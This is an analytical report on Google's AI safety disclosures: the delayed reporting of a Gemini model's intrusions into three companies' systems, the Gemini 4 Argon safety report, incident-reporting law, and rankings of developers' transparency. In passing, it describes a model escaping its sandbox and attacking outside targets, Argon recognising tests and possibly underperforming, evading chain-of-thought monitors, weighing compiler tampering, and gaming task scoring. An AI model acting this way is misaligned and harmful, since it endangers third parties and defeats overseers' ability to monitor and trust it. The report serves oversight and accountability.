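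Anthropic, too, acted partly under pressure. OpenAI's announcement had drawn attention to the whole industry, and Anthropic may have expected its own incidents to come out. But Google was under the same pressure, which grew with each new disclosure.

### Why launch documents did not reveal the intrusions

The public first learned of the intrusions from the Journal, so no model card that Google published before 18 September can have disclosed them. Google published two of those cards, for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, after Irregular had told it about the intrusions. Also on 2 September, Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a restricted cybersecurity model whose users had an obvious interest in knowing that a Gemini model had recently attacked the wrong targets.

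Google might point out that a model card describes one model and that the intrusions may have involved another. Irregular usually tests at least the model awaiting release and an older one for comparison, so the model involved may already have been on sale, or may never have gone on sale. Model cards are therefore a poor place to look for incidents, because their contents depend on which model a company is launching, while an incident may concern an old model, an unreleased one or a fault at a supplier. A developer needs another way to report incidents, with a deadline that runs from the day it learns of them.

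Google was the last of the four developers to speak publicly about the intrusions, although it had published the cards for its main models on launch day for over a year and its much longer report on Gemini 4 Argon appeared within weeks of the September confirmation. Documentation lag therefore does not measure how quickly Google discloses unplanned, unflattering events. Google also revealed less than it could have. It had not named Irregular among the outside testers of its earlier models, so the public learned of the firm's work on Gemini through the press, much as it had learned of UK AISI's role in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

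### Promises and laws on incident reporting

Google probably broke no promise by staying silent. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting incidents. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google aims to inform governments only when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and nobody has suggested that this model did. The G7 code comes closest to requiring disclosure, since developers are supposed to work towards reporting incidents to one another and to governments, civil society and academia. But the code does not specify when the public should be told, and Google can say that it told the authorities and the victims.

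The laws in force do not seem to have required an earlier public statement either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state agency, but it defines these mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the reports are not public. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators. If Gemini did no damage, as Google maintains, neither law is likely to have required a report. The Record raised the possibility that the Irregular incidents also fell under computer misuse and data protection laws, but those mostly cover the intrusion itself and any personal data it exposed.

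US federal lawmakers were still debating several AI safety bills when the story broke, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. Two days after Google's confirmation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government wanted to work with China on a system for disclosing potentially serious AI incidents.

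## The Gemini 4 Argon safety report

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, twelve days after it confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. It needed a strong model. According to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*, Google had dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, promised for June, and several leaders of the Gemini project had left. Demis Hassabis, to whom the UK lawmakers had addressed their letter, had stepped aside as chief executive of Google DeepMind.

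Google withheld Argon from ordinary customers until 13 October. That day it published a 14-page model card and the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

### Who could use the model, and when

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". Members of Google's Fairwind Program were the first outsiders to get it. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes them as governments and trusted partners that need Google's most advanced cybersecurity models. Google said it would give them and its own staff a version without cyber guardrails, which limit what the model will do in cybersecurity.

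Google delayed wider access while it improved its safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* lists four areas of this work: misuse, prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), monitoring for misalignment, and the sandboxes (sealed environments) the model runs in. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

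Paying customers around the world got access to Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. In a post that day, quoted in Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said these customers were developers and businesses on paid plans and subscribers to the Pro and Ultra tiers of Google's AI service. Mynavi News' *Google、「Gemini 4 Argon」を一般公開* (2026) calls this general availability, but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that people with free accounts still could not use the model.

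The documentation lag from the wider release was therefore zero. The lag from the restricted release was 13 days, or slightly less if the Fairwind partners received the model only in October, as Engadget writes. It may also have been longer, because CNA names four organisations, including Deloitte and LexisNexis, that tested Argon early as customers, but does not give the dates.

Zero days is the fairer figure to compare with the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because anyone with a free account could use that model within days of its release, whereas the Fairwind partners were a vetted group. Even the lawmakers' definition of deployment starts only when the public can use a model. Google was also still changing the safeguards that the report describes.

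But Google could have published its findings on the model's capabilities at the start. It published favorable benchmark scores on 30 September, such as 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long programming tasks. For 13 days, the partners had the version with the fewest restrictions, while the public knew only that Google considered the model's cyber skills sensitive.

Google DeepMind may not have needed to finish its tests by then, because its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) exempts some small, low-risk releases. It is unclear whether Google relied on that exemption for Fairwind. The exemption would be harder to apply now, since Google said on 13 October that it would open the program to hundreds of additional partners. The report has a two-page section on trusted access, which includes Fairwind, but Google's index has no card for either of the two restricted cyber models that came before Argon.

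### How Google organised the report

The dangerous-capability material runs from page 13 to past page 90. For comparison, the Future of Life Institute counted eight pages on frontier risks and half a page on external evaluations in the longer Gemini 2.5 Pro card (*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025).

| Subject | Pages in the Argon report |
|---|---|
| Introduction and executive summary | 5–7 |
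| Safeguards, monitoring and trusted access | 8–12 |
| Overview of the FSF assessment, including outside testing | 13–20 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | 21–32 |
| Cyberattacks | 33–39 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40–54 |
| Tests of the safeguards against misuse | 55–62 |
| Loss of control: capability thresholds | 63–73 |
| Automation of AI research: holistic assessment | 74–78 |
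| Loss of control: holistic assessment | 79–89 |
| Alignment assessment | From 90 |

The length of each section in the report is a poor guide to how serious the risk is. Manipulation takes up 15 pages, although Google does not list it among the thresholds that Argon may be approaching, while cyberattacks, the main reason for the restricted release, take up seven.

The last three rows of the table are new kinds of assessment. In the first, Google looks at how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind. It had previously reported mainly on set tasks, such as those in RE-Bench, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten the human reference solutions on average. But Google has to look at its own laboratory, rather than a benchmark, to judge whether a model has reached either of the two Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for AI research in version 3.1 of the FSF. One is that a model "has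 been used to accelerate AI development" to well above historical rates. The other is that a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

The report finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but says some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. On the day it published the report, Google also told customers that teams using Argon in its coding tool Antigravity had increased code submissions by AI agents by more than 35% and reduced rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change, by nearly a third. Both claims can be true, because writing code is one step in research and progress may be limited by something else, such as computing power or good ideas. But the finding about acceleration rests on records that only Google holds, and an outsider would have trouble challenging the word "significant".

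The second new assessment concerns loss of control, in which a model acts in ways that people can no longer oversee or stop. Google combines evidence from different tests and safeguards into an overall judgement and spends about three pages on the assumptions behind it. Publishing these assumptions is useful because a critic who rejects one can work out how much of the conclusion still holds.

The third, on alignment, deals with what the model tends to do, including cheating, overreach, and specification gaming (satisfying the literal wording of a task while defeating its purpose). The capability thresholds cover what the model could do if it tried, or if someone asked it to. In November 2025, Google described some troubling behavior by Gemini 3 Pro in an appendix, but it now gives the subject a separate assessment.

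Google had checked Gemini 3.7 Flash against Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) before Argon. The Argon report has separate sections for TCLs beside those for the CCLs.

### What Google found

Google reported a "significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models in the areas that the FSF covers. It could not rule out that Argon without its safeguards was approaching three thresholds. The table paraphrases FSF version 3.1's definitions of these thresholds and its requirements for models that reach them.

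| Threshold | Definition | What follows if a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Uplift Level 1 (a CCL) | The model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | An assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, a safety case, and internal approval before outside release |
| CBRN Uplift Level 1 (a CCL); for Argon, the concern is biological information | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same |
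| Stealth and Situational Awareness (a TCL) | The model understands its setting and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | Periodic assessments of the remaining risk, covering risky uses inside Google as well, and internal approval; no safety case |

The biological finding is worse than the one for Gemini 3 Pro, which stayed below the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google reported a similar finding for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, but withdrew that finding after further analysis. The stealth finding also differs from Google's August 2026 conclusion that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached no TCL.

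The everyday safety results were mostly better. Google reported that Argon's hallucination rate had fallen by more than two thirds, that it was less likely than Gemini 3.1 Pro to produce forbidden content, and that it resisted prompt injections "in most test scenarios". The exceptions matter because Google sells Argon to carry out long tasks on its own, often using other companies' applications.

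The report's CBRN chapter also has a section on whether Argon recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Deliberate underperformance would make every other score in the chapter unreliable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had complained about the lack of detail on Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed the Argon documents on his blog and concluded that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did. He thought it was unclear how much this affected the results, with evidence in both directions.

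He also drew a mixed conclusion about Google's ability to supervise the model. One of Google's main safeguards is monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. By default, people can follow Argon's reasoning. When the model has an incentive to evade the monitor, it often can, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Google says it avoids training Argon directly against its monitors because a model trained that way might learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them.

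Mowshowitz also quotes Argon's reasoning about whether to tamper with a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software. The model decided against it, reasoning that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Its motive was apparently concern about how it would look, which is less reassuring than a belief that tampering was wrong.

### What "cannot rule out" commits Google to

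Google says it cannot rule out that Argon is approaching two CCLs. This is a weaker claim than the one it made about Deep Think, when it could not rule out that the model had reached a CCL. Mowshowitz summarises the Argon finding as "potentially crossing key thresholds", which goes a little further than Google did.

If a model has crossed only the alert threshold, Google needs a response plan but no safety case. The plan usually centers on safeguards, but it may consist of moving the alert threshold if Google judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risks are acceptable. The FSF has no separate rule for a model that may be approaching a CCL. The alert threshold seems the closest match, because Google defines crossing it as a sign that a model may reach the CCL in the foreseeable future.

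By its own account, Google did more than the minimum. It says it added safeguards in response to the new capabilities, built a platform to monitor AI agents and deal with problems, and tested its defences against jailbreaks.

Even so, Google might not have had to withhold Argon. When it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google may consider what other companies' models can already do. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Argon adds little risk. This is reasonable up to a point, since withholding one model achieves little while attackers can use another. But the standard can fall as rivals release more dangerous models, and a company that follows its policy exactly could release a model it would have considered unacceptable a year earlier.

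The thresholds have become harder for outsiders to check. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google defined the cyber CCL as a fall of at least 90% in the cost of high-impact attacks. Version 3.1 of the FSF refers only to "sufficient uplift" for additional severe harm. The 90% figure was hard to measure, but experts could at least have debated whether a model met it, whereas the new definition lets Google decide how much uplift is sufficient.

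Google's cyber finding covers the model without safeguards, and Fairwind partners receive a version without the cyber guardrails. For them, protection comes mostly from vetting and whatever monitoring Google keeps in place. This may be worthwhile, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, but it depends heavily on how carefully Google chooses its partners, and more so as their number grows.

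### The outside testers

Google separates "independent external safety testing" from its work with other third parties. The report gives an overview of the independent tests, and the chapters on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation each have a section on them, so readers can compare Google's conclusions with what outsiders found. The assessment of the loss-of-control thresholds has no such section, which is a pity, because outsiders' most worrying finding on Gemini 3 Pro was its propensity for strategic deception.

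Launch coverage does not include the names of the companies that ran these tests or the dates they received Argon. Google DeepMind (2025) named three testing companies for Gemini 3. The early customers CNA lists were trying the model for their own work, and nothing suggests that they tested it for severe risks.

On Monday 12 October, the day before Argon's wider release, the British minister Kanishka Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, including Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Narayan had declined to discuss such tests in January. This time, the public learned of the test unusually early, and from the government rather than from a press inquiry to Google.

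The institute therefore had Argon before paying customers did, whereas it received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. Narayan did not say when its access to Argon began, so it may have had the model for anywhere from a day to several weeks. If the evaluations were still under way on 12 October, Google is very unlikely to have had the complete results when it published its report a day later, or when it gave the model to its Fairwind partners. There is no public evidence that Google waited for the results.

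Britain's access was also less secure than it looked. Politico had reported in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan as saying that his government had been working for weeks with the Americans and the developers "to retain access". Politico did not name Google among the companies asked, but Google's statement of 30 September put the American process first.

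That statement also addressed an earlier omission, since Google had not said whether the US government, its home government under the Seoul commitments, had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google disclosed that it was engaged in the process for Argon before most customers could use the model, but did not explain what the process involved or its results.

### Google's reason for reporting more

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google says it chose to expand its reporting because frontier models are advancing quickly and dealing with their risks responsibly "requires greater transparency and accountability to the public". Google does not mention the criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro in that passage. On the day of the release, Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach to a wider audience in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

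Google's explanation fits its findings, because a company that has said it cannot rule out serious dangers has more to explain than one whose model stayed well below every threshold. It fits Google's recent past less well, since models had been advancing quickly all year while the company's safety documents got shorter. The one for Gemini 3.8 Flash had only four sentences on severe risks. Critics and new laws may also have played a part.

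Under the narrowest reading of its White House commitment, Google had to publish a report on Argon only if the model beat every rival. According to Engadget, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave Argon the same overall score as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google did not argue that this tie exempted it from publishing a report, though it could have.

### What reviewers made of it

Mowshowitz approved of the report's length, commenting "This is The Way". He found no sign that Argon was alarmingly dangerous and thought it behaved well by ordinary measures, with excellent resistance to prompt injection.

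He still called the report frustrating. He wrote that Google often focused on the wrong details and gave scores without the information readers needed to interpret them. He found the table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing". The model card drew a similar complaint because its only statement about the red teaming results was that they "satisfied required launch thresholds". The April 2025 card had used similar wording, with its reference to "low violation rates".

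His most serious accusation was that Google chose its comparisons so that Argon always won. In some tests it compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash, its newest model, and in others with Gemini 3.1 Pro, its last large one. He thought the clearest case was the results on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. The executive summary follows the same pattern, comparing Argon with 3.1 Pro on forbidden content and with 3.8 Flash on prompt injection.

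The reasons for this may be innocent. Google may not have run every test on both models, and each model is a natural comparison for some purposes. But the effect is the same whatever the motive, and Google could easily remove the suspicion by including results for both models in every table. Until it does, readers have reason to treat "better than the previous model" as a weak claim.

Mowshowitz was also wary of the move towards holistic assessments, which he saw at other developers too. He argued that running many tests and then judging the overall picture works if a company has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules, but fails completely if those in charge only want to look safe. He thought that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made reasonable decisions so far, but that none of them would commit to anything in advance.

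This is probably the best objection to the new parts of the report. A fixed test can be too easy or measure the wrong thing, but a company that has announced the passing score is committed to it. A holistic judgement can consider evidence that no single test captures, but it also lets a company explain away almost any bad result. Google is not known to have replied publicly to the review, and few other specialists seem to have examined the report at comparable length.

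### What an outsider can now check

The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card mentioned the FSF in a list but gave no results under it. The Argon report shows which thresholds Google is worried about and which dangers it had in mind when it designed the tests. The overview and the chapters on cyberattacks and manipulation also have sections on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Specialists can therefore criticise specific choices, such as how hard Google tried to draw out the model's abilities or what kind of attacker it tested against.

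Releasing the report with the model also helps, because anyone with a paid account can try to reproduce some of the results on hallucinations, refusals and prompt injection in the model Google is selling. In 2025, the account of outside testing described a version that was no longer the latest by the time it was published.

The severe risks are harder to check. Customers cannot test Argon without its safeguards, and Mowshowitz notes that Google describes those safeguards only vaguely, which he attributes to trade secrecy. He also found many scores impossible to interpret, so a reader may know Argon's score on a test but not how close the model is to causing serious harm. The outside testers and the two governments are best placed to judge, because they had early access or took part in the process before release. If they published their own findings, the public would no longer have to rely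 on Google's summary of them.

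## How Google's record compares with other developers'

Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all released models in 2025 with safety documents that were late, thin or missing, while Anthropic usually published a long system card with the model. Google seems to fall in the middle on that evidence, and most researchers who score AI companies place it between Anthropic and Meta. But the scores combine very different kinds of disclosure, and Google is near the top on some and near the bottom on others.

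### Similar lapses in 2025

The closest match to Gemini 2.5 Pro is OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. It also went 22 days without a safety report after its release in February 2025, a month before Google's model came out, so Google did not start the practice of releasing first and documenting later.

OpenAI said it published no safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. The scope clause of the White House commitments gives some support to that reason. It was also a more candid defence than Google's, because it relied on the model's capability, which outsiders can test, whereas Google relied on its own label, "experimental". But OpenAI left readers with less information, since Google eventually published three substantial documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

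Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card, but Meta did not follow it with a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. This was arguably a more serious omission than Google's because Llama 4 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Google can withdraw a model if later tests reveal a problem, but Meta cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

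xAI still had no safety report for Grok 4 at the end of August 2025, at least four weeks after release. It did publish a model card for a later model, Grok 4.1, in November.

Google's lapse was in the middle of this group in severity. Google was as late as OpenAI had been with Deep Research, but it eventually published far more than Meta did on Llama 4 or OpenAI did on GPT-4.1. This comparison makes Google's lapse look slightly less serious than it was, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was its flagship model, so the missing information mattered more than it did for GPT-4.1.

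### What the companies published afterwards

By December 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had published safety documents for newer models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared these documents and Meta's for Llama 4. It found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety evaluation, including tests by several outside organisations, and that Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the most detailed account of the whole system, from the risks of letting the model act on its own to research on its internal workings. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

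They also credited Google with detailed sections on safety and severe risks for Gemini 3. But they cited only the model card, not the separate report on severe risks, which contained most of Google's results, so they probably underrated what Google had published.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent comparison in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026. The index placed Google slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI on risk assessment because Google's model cards were less detailed, but far ahead of the other six companies. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro fits this criticism, since it gave few details of Google's tests.

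Anthropic has the best record on launch documents but not on outside testing. One reviewer wrote that it had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Google had no formal audit either, and both Google and OpenAI pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence.

OpenAI was the only company to disclose when its outside testing took place relative to its own staff's use of a model. It admitted that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The same may be true of Google, which has not said. If most of the risk comes from use inside the company, as one critic of the lawmakers' letter argued, OpenAI's disclosure matters more than the date of a model card.

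By mid-2026, Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and was doing more internal and external tests, although none on manipulation. xAI's record had worsened. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in the company's risk assessment, which included no data on whether its models could automate AI research. For the first time since the index began, xAI also did not return the institute's survey, which Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all returned.

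Developers have released several models since these judgements were made. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, about two weeks after Argon went on general sale, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Carbon on a widely used capability index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). The institute's evidence also predates Google's four-sentence treatment of severe risks for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the press report on Gemini's intrusions and the 217-page Argon report. The first two would probably have lowered Google's grade and the third raised it.

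### How researchers have scored the developers

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most favourable to Google. They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two authors separately scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest in discussion.

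Google scored 76.7%, behind OpenAI at 83.3% and Anthropic at 80.0%. The average was 53.3%. Google scored 86% on the seven public-reporting indicators, behind only Anthropic, which scored 100%. OpenAI and Meta both scored 71%. The one indicator Google missed in this group concerned adversarial testing used to decide whether a model was fit for release. Kevin Bankston complained about much the same gap in the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card.

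These scores show that Google had a good record compared with its peers before its best-known lapse. They are weak evidence of punctuality, because a company could earn the point for safety evaluations with a report published months after the model. Google's late results of June 2024 would have earned the same credit as results published on launch day.

Wang and colleagues also found that only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with a government, through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They found no such agreement for Google. Google was therefore already behind both companies on government testing when people began asking who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

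*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took a much broader view of transparency, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. About a third of the indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labour and energy. The rest cover the model itself, its release, and how people use it. Companies averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came joint last with 14.

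Google was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36 points. Wan and colleagues list it second in that group, after Anthropic, which would make it fifth overall if the list runs in order of score. Google's total fell by 6 points from the previous edition, compared with 5 for Anthropic, 14 for OpenAI and 29 for Meta. But only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between editions, and the researchers made several of the others stricter, so Google may have disclosed as much as before and still lost points. Comparing the companies with each other is more reliable, and suggests that Google held up better than OpenAI or Meta.

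The index assessed Google on Gemini 2.5, the model family at the center of the dispute. Google, OpenAI and Meta gave the researchers their own transparency reports, while the researchers collected the information on Anthropic and xAI themselves. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still gave Google no points in the category for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. OpenAI and xAI also scored zero there. Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote both this index and the White House study, joined Google in October 2025, after the index scores were final. The 2025 edition was still current in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its findings.

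The Future of Life Institute's index relies much more on judgement. Its reviewers looked at evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave each company a letter grade for each area, with no fixed weights. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. Google came third of nine with 2.01, almost exactly halfway between first-placed Anthropic and fourth-placed Meta.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), published in July, gave Google a score of 1.76, a C−. The institute announced that edition under the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Google rose to a C in the winter edition and kept that grade in summer 2026, when its score barely met the 2.0 minimum for a C.

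| | Wang and colleagues, overall | Wang and colleagues, public reporting | Wan and colleagues, change from 2024 to 2025 | Future of Life Institute, summer 2025 | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 100% | −5 | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 71% | −14 | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google | 76.7% | 86% | −6 | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 71% | −29 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
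| xAI | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | First scored in 2025 | 1.23 | 0.65 |

The institute's overall grades understate its reviewers' opinion of Google's documents. Google received a C+ for risk assessment and a B− for information sharing, the two areas closest to safety documentation. OpenAI received the same grades in both. Google trailed OpenAI overall because of its safety framework, its governance and its plans for controlling future systems.

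### Why the scores disagree

Google ranks below Anthropic and above Meta in all three studies. Its position relative to OpenAI varies, mostly because the studies count different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit for measures such as bug bounties and the protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), on which OpenAI did well. Wan and colleagues put more emphasis on training data and how people use a model, on which OpenAI scored poorly.

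Assessors disagree much more about xAI. Mamirov and colleagues found that xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic led the industry, each meeting about 80% of their criteria. In the same month, Wan and colleagues ranked xAI joint last with 14 points out of 100, and the Future of Life Institute later gave it an F.

Mamirov and colleagues measured how complete each model's documentation was, using an automated system that scored 50 models for less than $3. The system searches the web for documents about a model, and three language models then vote on whether each topic on a list receives detailed treatment, a brief mention or nothing. A company can score well by writing specifically about every topic, even if the tests it describes were weak or the results worrying. The institute's reviewers, by contrast, judged the quality of the tests.

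The choice of topics also helped xAI. The list of severe risks includes weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but not the automation of AI research. The lack of data on that subject therefore did not lower xAI's score, although it was one of the "gaping holes" that the institute's reviewer complained about. A company also gets half a percentage point for stating a model's release date but nothing for publishing the document on that date, so the scores could not reflect the lapse for which critics attacked Google.

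Automated scoring may have added errors. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent alongside their own researchers, and it found useful information the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company. But it also returned material that only looked relevant, and experts had to sort through the results. Mamirov and colleagues relied on the language models to judge relevance. A system that searches everything a company has published might also count results that Google reported for a different model towards a Flash model's score.

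Some of the gap may reflect real improvement at xAI, since Wan and colleagues assessed Grok 3, a model from early 2025, while Mamirov and colleagues could use the Grok 4.1 card. The institute also based its F partly on Grok's behaviour, including reports that people used it to create sexual images of minors, as well as on what xAI wrote about it. Even so, the F is better evidence about xAI's safety documents than the 80%, because reviewers specifically criticised the tests behind those documents.

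### Where Google is in the middle, and where it is not

Until June 2026, Google's safety documents contained less information than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but far more than those of Meta and xAI. The Argon report may have brought Google level with Anthropic and OpenAI, but none of these studies has compared that report with the two companies' latest documents.

Since August 2025, Google has been either among the fastest developers to publish safety information or among the slowest. It publishes the cards for its main models on launch day, but it was slow to disclose Gemini's intrusions into other companies' systems and was the last of four developers to report such intrusions.

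Google has been no better than OpenAI at acknowledging lapses. Google denied breaking its promises, and OpenAI claimed that GPT-4.1 did not need a report. Anthropic had no comparable lapse over a launch document, so its record doesn't show whether it would have admitted one. Google does cooperate with outside assessors. It answered the institute's survey and wrote its own report for the transparency index, which Anthropic did not do, but neither task required Google to concede that a critic was right.

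It is harder to judge whether Google's practices will last. Its scores have been steadier than those of OpenAI and Meta, but the detail in its documents rose with Gemini 3 Pro, fell for most of 2026 and rose again with Argon. The level of detail is intermediate only on average, and a customer choosing a particular model gets either a full account or a thin one. None of the leading developers has consistently kept its promises unchanged. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause if a model approached a dangerous level.

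Google is ahead of OpenAI in documenting its cheaper public models. It publishes at least a short card for them, whereas OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1. However, Google has published no cards for two of its restricted cyber models. Restricting access to such models is common, and PYMNTS reports that OpenAI also limits its cybersecurity model to vetted users, but this does not explain the missing cards.

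Google's short cards for Flash models also leave out a lot that customers might want to know. Gray Swan, which had tested Gemini 3.8 Flash for Google, later ran its own tests of how often models cheat by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8% of cases, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's framework does not include this kind of cheating among its severe risks, and the result does not show that Google concealed anything. But it is a poor result for a model with so little safety documentation. Argon had one of the best results in Gray Swan's separate tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

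## Whether criticism caused the fuller disclosures

Criticism probably led Google to name its outside testers in August 2025, and it may have brought some of the Gemini 2.5 Pro documents forward by several weeks. Criticism explains the longest reports less well, because Google published one full report for each generation of Gemini, as it had said in April 2025 that it would, and organised the latest of them much as European rules require.

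### What each explanation predicts

Five things could plausibly have led Google to publish more, and each would have left different traces.

| If the main cause was | The changes should come | They should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Days or weeks after a complaint | What the critics asked for, such as testers' names |
| Plans Google had already announced | On the announced schedule, whatever critics say | What Google had promised |
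| Binding law | Around the date a duty begins, and for every model it covers | The items the law lists, often in its vocabulary |
| Models nearing dangerous thresholds | With the riskiest models, in any month | Most detail on the dangers the model is near |
| Rivals' longer reports | Some months after the rivals' reports | Similar sections and formats |

These causes often coincided. Within about a month in the summer of 2025, Google agreed to follow a European code on AI safety, released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with a warning about weapons, and received the UK lawmakers' letter. Almost anything it did that autumn could have been a response to any of the three.

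Criticism may also have affected disclosures indirectly, by encouraging regulation. Transformer concluded from the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card that only regulation would get companies to behave responsibly. If complaints like that helped persuade legislators, someone comparing dates would attribute to the law an effect that was partly due to criticism.

### What European and Californian law requires

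The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, such as Gemini, since 2 August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Google said on 30 July that it would sign the code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover under these rules. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, into compliance.

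Under the code, the developer of a highly capable model writes a Safety and Security Model Report and sends it to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market. In it, the developer explains how it assessed severe risks, what safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public has no right to see this report. Signatories promise the public only a summary, and only as far as publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave sensitive commercial information out of the summary.

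The code's requirements for outside testing are stricter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model has already proved comparably safe or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get adequate access, for example to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But the code does not require signatories to name the evaluators publicly.

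California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires more public disclosure. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish its safety framework, and must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card can serve as the report, and there is no minimum length. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

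SB 53 also settles much of the argument over whether "experimental" releases count as deployment. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have claimed that exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it said it wanted feedback, but that would have been hard to defend for a model open to hundreds of millions of people.

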